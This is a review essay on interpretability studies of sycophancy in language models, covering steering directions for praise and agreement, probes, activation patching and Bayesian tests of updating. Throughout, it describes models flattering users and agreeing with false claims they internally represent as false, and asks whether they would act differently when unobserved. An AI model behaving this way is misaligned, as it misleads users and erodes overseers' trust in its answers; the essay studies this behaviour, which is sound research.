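| Model gives the user's answer | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model gives a different answer | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Praise has no place in the grid because a compliment can accompany any of the four.

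### How the experiment works

To decide which answers the model already knew, the team asked each question neutrally and compared the probability of the right answer *y\** with that of the most probable wrong one, *y′*. The model passed if

$$\log p(y^*) - \log p(y') \ge 1$$

and if at least 80 per cent of 50 sampled replies were correct. The inequality means that the right answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as its nearest rival.

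The questions came from nine datasets. One has 8,000 simple arithmetic items. The other eight have about 4,000 items each and cover the countries that cities belong to, the meanings of Spanish words, comparisons of size, and general factual and counterfactual claims. The team studied Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, and most of the published results come from Qwen3-30B. All five models had already been through assistant training, so the study can't show whether any division it finds comes from the pretraining text or from the later training.

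For each behaviour *b*, the team computed a difference-in-means direction $w_b$, with all the other examples as the contrast. They then scored each reply by how far its activation points along the direction:

$$ \mathrm{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot w_b.$$

They judged each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. A direction that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

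The directions came from activations on the marker that closes the reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, they had an AUROC of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on general claims, while directions taken two tokens earlier reached only 0.68 and 0.56. The directions therefore summarise a finished reply. A motive to please would have to operate earlier, while the model is still selecting what to write.

### The split between true and false agreement

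In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They start to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine has fallen to about 0.07. From layer 30 they partly converge again. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of them stays below 0.2 at every depth. The other four models have the same pattern.

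A classifier built from these directions recognised sycophantic agreement more reliably using the late layers than the early ones. Across 10,000 examples of sycophantic agreement from Llama-3.3-70B, it labelled 5,763 correctly using the early layers and mistook 4,213 for genuine agreement. Using the late layers, it labelled 9,251 correctly.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found the split somewhat surprising, because agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one can look the same from outside. They say it supports the view of sycophancy as "an induced policy, not just an echo bias". A model with an echo bias would repeat the user's answer whatever it was. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, so they are suggesting that the model treats agreeing with a false claim as a different act from agreeing with a true one.

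But a model with no such policy could produce the same geometry. Suppose that a model adds a direction *a* to its activations whenever its answer matches the user's, and a direction *f*, at right angles to *a*, whenever its answer is false. Nothing in this model is specific to sycophancy. Its average activation is *a* + *f* for sycophantic agreement, *a* for genuine agreement, *f* for incorrect disagreement and 0 for correct disagreement. If the four cases are equally common, the difference-in-means directions are

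$$w_{\text{syc}} = (a+f) - \tfrac{1}{3}(a + f + 0) = \tfrac{2}{3}(a+f),$$

$$w_{\text{gen}} = a - \tfrac{1}{3}\big((a+f) + f + 0\big) = \tfrac{2}{3}(a-f),$$

and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|f\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|f\|^2}.$$

In early layers, before the model represents the answer as false, *f* is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when *f* is as long as *a*, and a value of 0.07 requires *f* to be about 93 per cent as long as *a*. The measured curve is therefore what one would expect from a model that represents agreement early and falsity a little later. That order would not show that falsity plays any part in whether the model agrees. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

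This simpler explanation doesn't apply to praise, whose direction is nearly at right angles to both kinds of agreement.

### Steering each behaviour

A model can use two directions together even if they differ geometrically, so the team also steered with them. They added each direction to the residual stream, one layer at a time, and measured how much the target behaviour and the other behaviours changed. The table shows these changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

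| Model | Direction | Change in the target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
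| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

These averages include many layers where steering did little. The team counted a layer as selective if steering moved the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. They treated side effects below one point as one point. Between 11 and 63 per cent of layers met this standard, depending on the model and the behaviour. In Qwen3-30B the effects began around layer 20, soon after the directions diverge.

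The evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement are separate is weaker than it appears from the table. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered Qwen3-30B already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not rise and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall. The team steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction meaning "agree with the user" would also have passed this test. Steering it up would add agreement with false claims while genuine agreement stayed at its ceiling, and steering it down would reduce genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

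The evidence that praise is separate from agreement does not have this weakness. Sycophantic agreement started near zero, so it had plenty of room to rise when the team turned praise up, but it hardly moved in either Qwen model. The result was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where the praise direction had by far the study's largest effect on its target and also moved one of the agreement rates by almost 8 points. The two behaviours may be only mostly separate in that model, or a strong enough push along any direction may disturb other behaviours.

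### Removing directions and using harder questions

For another check, the team removed one behaviour's directions and tested whether they could still detect the others. At each layer they combined the directions for a behaviour from all nine datasets into a matrix *U*, with columns of length one at right angles to each other, and subtracted the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$\tilde{h} = h - U U^{\top} h.$$

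Removing the sycophantic-agreement directions lowered the AUROC for sycophantic agreement to between 0.44 and 0.55. Removing the praise directions had no effect on it, and removing the genuine-agreement directions lowered it only in the early layers, where the two kinds of agreement coincide. The team could still steer the model towards each behaviour after removing the directions for the other two. These results are reassuring but add little about praise, because removing a direction is unlikely to damage another that is almost at right angles to it.

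The team then used questions that real users might get wrong, from a sycophancy test based on the TruthfulQA benchmark. In one, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. The team did not apply the knowledge filter here, and the unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8 per cent of replies, so the rate had room to rise or fall. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered the rate by 4.5 points and steering towards it raised the rate by 2.9, while genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2 points. Steering towards genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. These effects fit two separate directions better than one general agreement direction, but they are small, even though the steering coefficient was 32, eight times the one in the main experiment.

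SYCON-Bench is a conversational test in which the user builds a false assumption into the discussion and keeps pressing it over several turns. It records the turn at which the model first stops challenging the user and how often the model reverses its position. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns earlier for genuine agreement, which the team describes as a thirteenfold difference. The gap in the number of reversals was much narrower (0.14 against 0.10). The team learned these directions from labelled SYCON-Bench replies, not from the arithmetic questions, so the test shows that a similar separation can be found in natural conversation, but not that the arithmetic directions apply there.

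### The praise was the researchers' own

Vennemeyer and colleagues made examples of praise by adding compliments, such as "That was such an insightful question", to the replies. They varied the phrasing and included neutral lookalikes, which guards against a direction that tracks one particular word, but the positive examples still differ from the negative ones only in containing a compliment. The resulting direction will therefore represent the presence of a compliment in the text. It may also capture whatever leads the model to give compliments on its own, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it does.

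The team's measure of praise has the same limitation. They had the model complete "you are" with a single adjective, which a classifier rated as negative, neutral or positive. Turning up the praise direction made the adjectives kinder. The register reading predicts this, but a model driven to please would probably also choose kinder adjectives, so the result does little to separate the two readings.

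The examples of sycophantic agreement probably have a similar problem. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim on the questions that passed the filter, so the researchers must have supplied most of these replies too. The direction computed from them then captures a model processing a false answer already in its own turn, and may not capture a model generating one itself.

There is also the question of what makes praise sycophantic. *Sycophantic Praise*, the follow-up study, measures how far the praise exceeds what the user deserved. If *P* is the amount of praise in a reply and *W* the amount warranted, the excess is

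$$X = \max(0,\; P - W),$$

and *W* rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect from that user. "Great job" is fair to a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum and excessive to an engineer. The earlier study avoided the problem by having its imaginary users introduce themselves as, for example, a mathematics professor at Caltech, which makes any gushing over 18 − 12 excessive. That choice gives clean labels, but it leaves no examples of deserved praise for comparison. The direction cannot distinguish flattery from encouragement if the team never gave it both.

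A simple follow-up would score the same compliment along the praise direction twice, once addressed to the child and once to the professor. If the direction marks a way of speaking, the two scores should be about equal. A higher score for the professor would mean that the model also represents the praise as undeserved. A model with a motive to please might use that information, but so might one that simply recognises flattery.

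Arithmetic is also an odd place to look for flattery. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised people more than they deserved in 41.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning but in only 0.3 per cent of replies to chemistry questions. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning. The follow-up also found excess praise in 29.0 per cent of replies from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the same size as the main model in the steering experiments, so natural flattery from this family of models is easy to collect. A direction built from it would be much better evidence than one built from compliments that researchers wrote.

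### Why a single "sycophancy" vector works anyway

Earlier researchers successfully steered sycophancy with a single vector, for example in work on "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits. If praise and agreement are separate, their success needs an explanation.

Vennemeyer and colleagues rely on a theorem published by EleutherAI, an AI research group. It covers cases where researchers label texts as showing or not showing a concept, but the labels are noisy or don't quite match the concept that the model uses. The difference-in-means direction for those labels is δ. A linear predictor scores an activation *x* as β · *x* plus a constant. If it does better on the labels than always making the same guess, then β · δ > 0. Adding a positive multiple of δ to the activation therefore raises the score of every such predictor. δ also has the largest guaranteed minimum effect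 among directions of the same length.

Suppose that half the examples labelled "sycophantic" contain false agreement, half contain flattery, and the model represents the two along perpendicular directions. The difference in means is then roughly the average of the two directions. If they are equally long, this vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so adding it to the activations pushes the model towards both behaviours. Successful steering with the vector therefore shows that the label "sycophantic" is correlated with something in the model, but not whether that something has one part or several.

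The theorem applies to the outputs of linear predictors, not directly to behaviour, so it explains why a blended vector is likely to work but doesn't guarantee that it will. Two researchers who label their examples differently will get different directions from the same model, even if the model has only one relevant representation. Different directions alone therefore don't show that praise and agreement are separate inside the model, and the case for separating them depends on steering results as well as geometry.

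### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues tested whether agreement is itself a single behavior. In their conversations, the user states a falsehood or a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the falsehood or stays neutral on the opinion, and the user objects with a stock phrase such as "No, that's not right." They then had Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B write the next reply, which is an advantage over using examples that researchers wrote. GPT-5 labelled each reply as giving in or standing firm, and a human who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 88.

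The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise giving in on facts, and tested it on opinions. They also trained a probe on opinions and tested it on facts. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
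| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe for giving in on either facts or opinions works almost as well on the other, which fits the cosine of 0.84 between the two steering directions. In Llama, where the cosine is −0.11, the probe trained on facts does little better than chance on opinions. Steering showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, the direction built from facts changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 82 points, compared with 80 for the direction built from opinions. In Llama, the facts direction changed it by 19 points and the opinions direction by 59.

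Gemma may have one general tendency to give in, as we would expect if it had a motive to please, but a control in the appendix suggests that the probes may be detecting its wording instead. A classifier trained only on the words of the replies, without activations, reached 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, almost as good as the probes. Gemma says explicitly that it is giving in. One of its replies about a fact begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and one about an opinion begins "You're right to push back." A direction for this apologetic wording would transfer between facts and opinions whether or not the model had an aim behind it.

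The same word-only classifier did less well on Llama, at 0.88 on facts and 0.84 on opinions, so Llama's activations carry somewhat more information than its wording does. The model with the more unified representation also has the more recognisable way of giving in. With only two models this may be a coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if some of the apparent unity came from register.

Different kinds of sycophancy are also easy to separate. A probe trained to tell giving in on facts from giving in on opinions reached an AUROC of 1.00 in both models, including Gemma, where the steering directions nearly coincide. Facts and opinions differ in topic and phrasing, and a model's activations have thousands of dimensions that can encode those differences. How well a direction transfers to a new kind of case is therefore better evidence than whether some direction can separate two kinds.

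In Llama, a single direction built from examples of both facts and opinions cut the rate of giving in on opinions to 14 per cent before the replies began to deteriorate. Separate directions for facts and opinions, each with its own strength, cut it to 7 per cent. The improvement on facts was smaller, with a rate of 9 per cent using separate directions and 11 per cent using the single one.

### One aim further upstream?

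A model could have separate directions for praise and agreement and still have a single aim of pleasing the user. Suppose an early layer computes how hard to try to please this user, and later layers use that quantity to produce both praise and agreement. Steering along the later praise direction would then add compliments without changing the early quantity or the amount of agreement, which is what the steering experiments found. To test for a common source, researchers would have to look at earlier layers, or check whether praise and false agreement rise and fall together across ordinary conversations. The data that Vennemeyer and colleagues built can't be used for the second check, because they deliberately varied praise and correctness independently.

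Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked further back in the model, though only at agreement. They ran a model on a question without any user opinion and saved the output of one attention head, one of the parallel units in each attention step that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then inserted that output into a run where the user had endorsed a wrong answer. If the correct answer returned, that head had been carrying the user's influence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final token around layer 12, well before the answer formed at layer 17. A small set of early heads carried this influence, and switching them off removed most of the sycophantic agreement while reducing accuracy only slightly on questions without an opinion. In the two other models they tested, the influence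 was spread over more heads.

Mostly the same heads produced this agreement in several formats. Of the ten heads with the largest effect, eight were the same when the questions no longer had lettered options, and eight were the same when the user proposed the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one. The result held even when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen the lightest element. Surface wording therefore can't explain this kind of agreement, which counts against extending the register reading from praise to agreement. When the user only expressed doubt, as in "Are you sure?", just four of the ten heads were the same, and several of the new ones seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

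These heads carry information about which answer the user prefers. A model trying to please would need that information, and so would a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence. The study did not look at praise. A next step would be to switch off the opinion heads in conversations where a model effusively praises a user's argument, and count the compliments. If they became rarer, praise and agreement would have a common source.

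Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for motives more directly in *Gotta Catch them all*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to act out one of three personalities in 948 situations involving social pressure. The first agrees out of warmth, the second flatters to win approval, and the third gives in to avoid conflict. A classifier that read only the replies identified the right personality 57.8 per cent of the time, but the model's activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 on. The three personalities also shared a dominant direction and used largely the same attention heads. This looks like a general disposition to please that is expressed in several ways.

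The way the team designed the personalities may explain the common direction, though. All three descriptions include flexibility, a willingness to accommodate other people, and this shared instruction should produce a shared pattern in the activations. Jain and colleagues say that it anticipates the common direction they found. When they removed the instructions and let the situations alone create the pressure, they could still separate the three kinds with 96.7 per cent accuracy. But the situations differ in their text as well as in the kind of pressure, and this check concerns what distinguishes the kinds rather than what they have in common. Removing the directions specific to each personality changed the model's output by less than 7 per cent, so the model didn't depend on them. The team does not claim to have found motives. They describe the names of the three kinds as convenient handles,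 and accept that the differences may come from regularities in the situations.

### The roses experiment again

When Templeton and colleagues turned up the praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model also stopped correcting a false claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues found no such effect with the praise direction in Qwen3-30B. The model's rate of agreement with misinformation on the TruthfulQA questions went from 49.8 to 50.0 per cent whether they increased or decreased praise. On this evidence, Qwen3-30B fits the register reading, because its tone can change while its claims stay the same.

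The two results may not conflict. The compliment in the roses reply depended on the false claim, and none of the arithmetic questions link the praise to the fact in this way. Steering strength may also matter, since the roses experiment used an extreme setting, and in Llama-3.1-8B the strongest praise steering also affected agreement the most.

Another difference is that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective, apparently in separate runs from the ones that measured agreement. The replies that counted towards the agreement rate may have contained no compliments. In the roses reply, the model praised the user and discussed the fact in the same few sentences, so its earlier words could influence what it said next.

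The missing experiment would strengthen the praise direction until the model praises the user effusively in its own words, then check its answer to 18 − 12 in the same reply. If the answer changed from 6 to 5, the researchers would need to delete the compliments and ask again with the steering still on. If the answer returned to 6, that would mean the compliments had caused the change, since a model that has just praised a user's arithmetic tends to stay consistent with that praise. If it stayed at 5, that would suggest the praise direction affects agreement itself.

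## When a model agrees with a false claim, does it still represent the truth?

A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 might simply be bad at subtraction. But if it worked out 6 and then gave the user's answer anyway, neither ignorance nor a gushing tone could explain the reply, since a model can gush and still answer 6. This is probably the best argument that false agreement comes from a motive to please. It requires that the right answer be present inside the model during the reply in which it agrees, and that an aim to please, not something simpler, displace that answer.

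### Reading an answer layer by layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of similar size on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered the questions on their own and again with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Some of these errors must be due to ignorance, because the team counted all the questions, including those that a model got wrong without the user's suggestion.

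To find out where in the network the opinion takes effect, they used the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Normally a model converts its residual stream into word probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer ℓ:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here Norm is the final rescaling step, *W* is the matrix that gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped at layer ℓ. Wang and colleagues then rescaled the logits of the four options so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. For example, if A, B, C and D have logits of 2, 5, 3 and 1, B's logit becomes 1 and C's becomes 0.5.

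In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two conditions diverged between layers 16 and 19. The right answer pulled ahead without the opinion, while the user's answer pulled ahead with it and dominated from about layer 19. The equivalent point in Qwen2.5-7B was layer 22.

When the user gives an opinion, the right answer never builds up a strong lead in the study's curves. Wang and colleagues observe this, although their title suggests that the model settles on the truth and then drops it. The result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that, in the same Llama model, the user's opinion reaches the final token well before the answer forms. The opinion therefore seems to influence the answer as it forms, rather than lead the model to misstate an answer it has already worked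 out.

The model may still represent the truth, though. The logit lens can only detect information that is already in the form of an output, and a model could represent a claim as false without yet favouring any particular answer.

### Swapping activations between runs

The logit lens shows a correlation between layers and answers, so the team tested for causes with activation patching, which swaps activations between runs. Chen and colleagues used the same method to find the heads that carry the user's opinion.

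Wang and colleagues patched Llama at layer 32 and Qwen at layer 27. Putting the activation from the plain question into the run with an opinion cut Llama's agreement by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 per cent. They take this as proof that late layers cause sycophancy. But layer 27 is Qwen's second-to-last layer, and layer 32 is Llama's last, followed only by the conversion into probabilities, so swapping Llama's activations there is very close to swapping the finished answers. Llama also agreed at about the same rate (46 to 49 per cent) when users actually gave an opinion and described their expertise, as we would expect if the swap had carried over the whole answer. The result is correct but is weak evidence about where in the model the opinion takes effect. Chen and colleagues' swaps of single attention heads in earlier layers are more informative.

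### A signal that the claim is false

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, searched for a signal of falsity in twelve models from five companies. One ranking ordered each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between prompts where the user's opinion was wrong and prompts where it was right. A second ranking compared their output on plain true and false statements. Depending on the model, the two rankings shared between 40 and 87 per cent of their top heads, whereas unrelated rankings would have about one top head in common.

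Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69 to 70 per cent. These heads seem to make the model less likely to agree, and the model can still judge statements without them. The same check on Qwen3-8B is less convincing because its accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, which is what guessing would produce if half the statements were true.

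Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway, and makes no claim about intent. The evidence for an internal signal of the error is good, but it is less clear that the signal is present when the model gives in. The measurements are averages over prompts with a wrong opinion, and Gemma-2-2B resisted the user in 72 per cent of such cases. The signal could therefore be strong when the model resists and faint when it gives in, and then giving in would look more like partial ignorance. Measuring the signal separately for the two kinds of reply would settle this. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that false and genuine agreement separate in late layers, which is some evidence that the signal survives when a model's reply is wrong, though they measured this after the reply had ended.

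*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) follows the process as it happens in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. At the end of each sentence of working, the study uses the model's activations to predict

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct answer})}{P(\text{user's wrong answer})}.$$

The predictions accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48 per cent in a much smaller one. So the activations encode both which way the model will go and how far it leans towards the user at each step. But the model computes its probabilities from its activations, so some success was guaranteed. Finding a lean towards the wrong answer in the activations also doesn't show that they separately represent the right one.

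### Why a readable signal can be hard to steer

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a common form of sycophancy in which the model answers correctly, the user says something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They trained linear probes on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to separate dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it kept its answer. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6 per cent accurate.

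They then steered the models along the probes' directions. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Random direction, MLPs | 42.6 | 44.7 |
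| Probe direction, selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction, selected attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

Baez and colleagues' summary that the probe's direction steered poorly in this study is true of the residual stream and the MLPs, but not of a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. In the residual stream and the MLPs, the probe directions had about as little effect as random ones. Steering the attention heads worked better, but the benefit shrank on other tests. On the ARC science questions, for instance, Gemma's rate only fell from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent.

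The gap arises because a probe finds whatever distinguishes two sets of examples, which need not be what causes the difference, so changing it may not change the model's behavior. Here the probes may be detecting an apology. In the example that Genadi and colleagues print, the model that gives in begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", and the model that stands firm doesn't. If the probes read activations from after those words, they could score very highly without detecting anything else. Baez and colleagues exposed the same problem with a word-only classifier.

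Steering along a probe's direction can also fail where steering along a different direction in the same place would work. Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues both changed the rate of agreement by adding difference-in-means directions to the residual stream, so the poor result with probes is not evidence that the residual stream has no influence on agreement. More generally, a probe that scores 99.6 per cent is not evidence that anyone has found the cause of agreement.

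Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier research. Steering along the truthful direction made the models' first and second answers more accurate but barely changed how often they gave in. Steering along the sycophancy direction changed how often they gave in but barely changed their accuracy. Accuracy and the tendency to back down can therefore vary separately, which counts against ignorance as a full explanation. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, whereas Pandey reports 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and falsity. I suspect the two studies measure different things. Pandey's sycophancy direction comes from comparing wrong opinions with right ones, so it tracks whether the user is mistaken, while Genadi and colleagues' direction tracks whether the model gives in.

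### When changing the answer is rational

People who say "I believe the answer is B" are presumably right more often than chance, so their belief is evidence, and a model that is unsure of its own answer should move some way towards B. If that is all that happens when a user's opinion replaces the true answer, the model need not be aiming to please.

Atwell and colleagues separate rational updating from sycophancy by checking a model against its own stated probabilities. They ask it how likely an outcome *X* is, how likely some evidence *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if *X* were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to state after learning *E*:

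$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}.$$

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A model reads half of a negotiation and puts the chance of a deal at 40 per cent. It then learns that both sides are willing to compromise, which it considers 60 per cent likely if a deal is coming and 20 per cent likely if not. By Bayes' rule it should now say

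$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.24}{0.36} \approx 67\%.$$

Suppose that the model actually says 70 per cent. When the prompt adds that someone called Emma expects a deal for this reason, the model says 75 per cent, and when the prompt says that the user expects one, it says 85 per cent. Atwell and colleagues measure these shifts in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes the three answers 0.85, 1.10 and 1.73. Emma's opinion moved the model by 0.25, and the user's moved it by 0.64 more than that. Only the extra 0.64 counts as sycophancy, because the two opinions carry about the same information. The user's opinion also took the model from 3 points above the rational answer, at 70 per cent, to 18 points above it.

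The real tests covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. The table gives the average shifts in log odds when the researchers asked for each probability once.

| Model | Third party's opinion, compared with none | User's opinion, compared with a third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
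| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The user's opinion had a significant extra effect in all six models, but its size varied a lot. A shift of 1.163 would move a probability from 50 to 76 per cent, while a shift of 0.069 would move it from 50 to 52. In GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total shift came from including an opinion in the prompt, no matter whose it was. If a test had only compared prompts with and without a user's opinion, the whole shift would have counted as sycophancy.

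Sycophancy can also improve a model's estimates by accident. When GPT-4o mini had updated its estimate less than Bayes' rule requires, the user's opinion reduced its error by 0.104 (on a scale where 1 is completely wrong). When it had already updated too much, the opinion increased its error by 0.097.

Even the extra effect of the user's opinion might be partly rational, because a user who asks about a negotiation may know more about it than Emma does. If models treat opinions as evidence, a professor's opinion should count for more than a beginner's. Wang and colleagues found that it didn't when the speaker was the user. Llama agreed with self-described beginners 48.7 per cent of the time and with self-described experts 45.8 per cent. They conclude that models fail to represent expertise, but results in their own appendix suggest otherwise. When the prompt described the same people in the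 third person ("they believe…"), Llama agreed with beginners 23.9 per cent of the time and with experts 35.3 per cent, and the other three "Instruct" models, which are trained as assistants, also agreed more with experts.

This result counts against the view that agreement is just rational updating, because these models seem able to give a stranger's credentials some weight, yet they ignore the user's. A learned motive to please could explain this, since beginners like to hear that they are right as much as professors do. A fixed response to the words "I believe" could explain it too.

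*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) usefully separates pressure from evidence by using three prompts. The first applies only pressure ("I think the answer is…", followed by "Are you sure?"), the second supplies a reference note, and the third presents the note's content as the user's own view. A model that yields to the first prompt but ignores the note is responding to pressure rather than evidence. A model trained never to change its answer would pass the first test and fail the other two.

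### Why a habit would look the same inside

Suppose that a model's score for each answer *a* is

$$s(a) = k(a) + g \cdot u(a),$$

where *k*(*a*) is the support from what the model learned in training, *u*(*a*) is 1 for the answer that the user endorsed and 0 for the others, and *g* is the weight that the opinion gets. This is a simplification, but it captures the main point. The model endorses the user's wrong answer *c* over the right answer *y\** whenever

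$$g > k(y^*) - k(c).$$

A model with a large *g* would produce every internal result described so far. The user's answer would overtake the correct one in the late layers, patching would restore the correct answer, and other heads could still represent the claim as false. These results don't depend on why *g* is large. It could reflect how reliable the user seems or how much approval the model stands to gain, or it could be a constant triggered by phrases like "I think the answer is".

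Some evidence favours the constant. The attention heads that Genadi and colleagues found most informative concentrate on the user's objection and the model's own apology, as one would expect of a response to a cue. Three of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, Falcon 7B, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, had probably only been pretrained, since their names don't include "Instruct". They still agreed with self-described beginners 51 to 91 per cent of the time, and agreed more when the opinion was in the first person (65 per cent against 43 in OPT). If so, human judges can't have taught them to do that. These models are weak, though, and their accuracy is far below chance once the user has suggested a wrong answer, so they may just be copying a letter from the prompt. Later training could strengthen the habit, since reward models tend to score agreement highly, or make it more flexible.

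When a model represents the truth but agrees with a false claim anyway, more than its tone has changed, which rules out the simplest version of the style-of-speech explanation. But this doesn't favour a motive to please over a habit of agreeing. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to keep the wording of the opinion the same and vary whether agreeing would win approval.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has most of the right design for testing this. It keeps only questions that a model answers correctly without help, and has the user endorse the most plausible wrong option, as chosen by a separate model. In one experiment, the user and an outside source back different wrong answers. Another varies who sees the model's answer. If the model agrees with the user only to win approval, it should behave differently when the user can't see its answer.

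I would add a case where the user wants an answer to be right but gives no opinion on whether it is, for example because they drew option B in an office sweepstake. A random draw is no evidence for B, and the prompt contains no "I think" to trigger a habit of agreeing.

| Change to the prompt | If the opinion works as evidence | If the phrase triggers a habit | If the model aims to please the user |
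|---|---|---|---|
| The user is an expert | More agreement | No change | Little change |
| The user will never see the answer | No change | No change | Less agreement |
| The user only hopes for B | No move towards B | No move towards B | Some move towards B |

The second row needs a control in which the answer is hidden from someone irrelevant, because any sentence about hidden answers might make the model answer as if it were taking an exam, where people try to be accurate. Even if hiding the answer from the user made no difference, the model could still have a motive to satisfy whoever scores it, because it could expect a grader to read the answer.

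Activation patching could then check the mechanism. The researchers would run the same question with the answer visible and with it hidden, and copy the activations on the words about the audience from the visible run into the hidden one. If false agreement returned, information about who is watching would be affecting *g*. A habit triggered by "I think the answer is" would not depend on that information.

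## Does training reward models for pleasing people?

The weight a model gives to a user's opinion could come from pretraining, or later training could have raised it by scoring agreeable answers highly. The view that sycophancy is a learned motive to please depends heavily on later training having done this, because a model is unlikely to learn to seek approval if training never rewarded approval.

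### What human judges prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the team examined what such feedback rewards.

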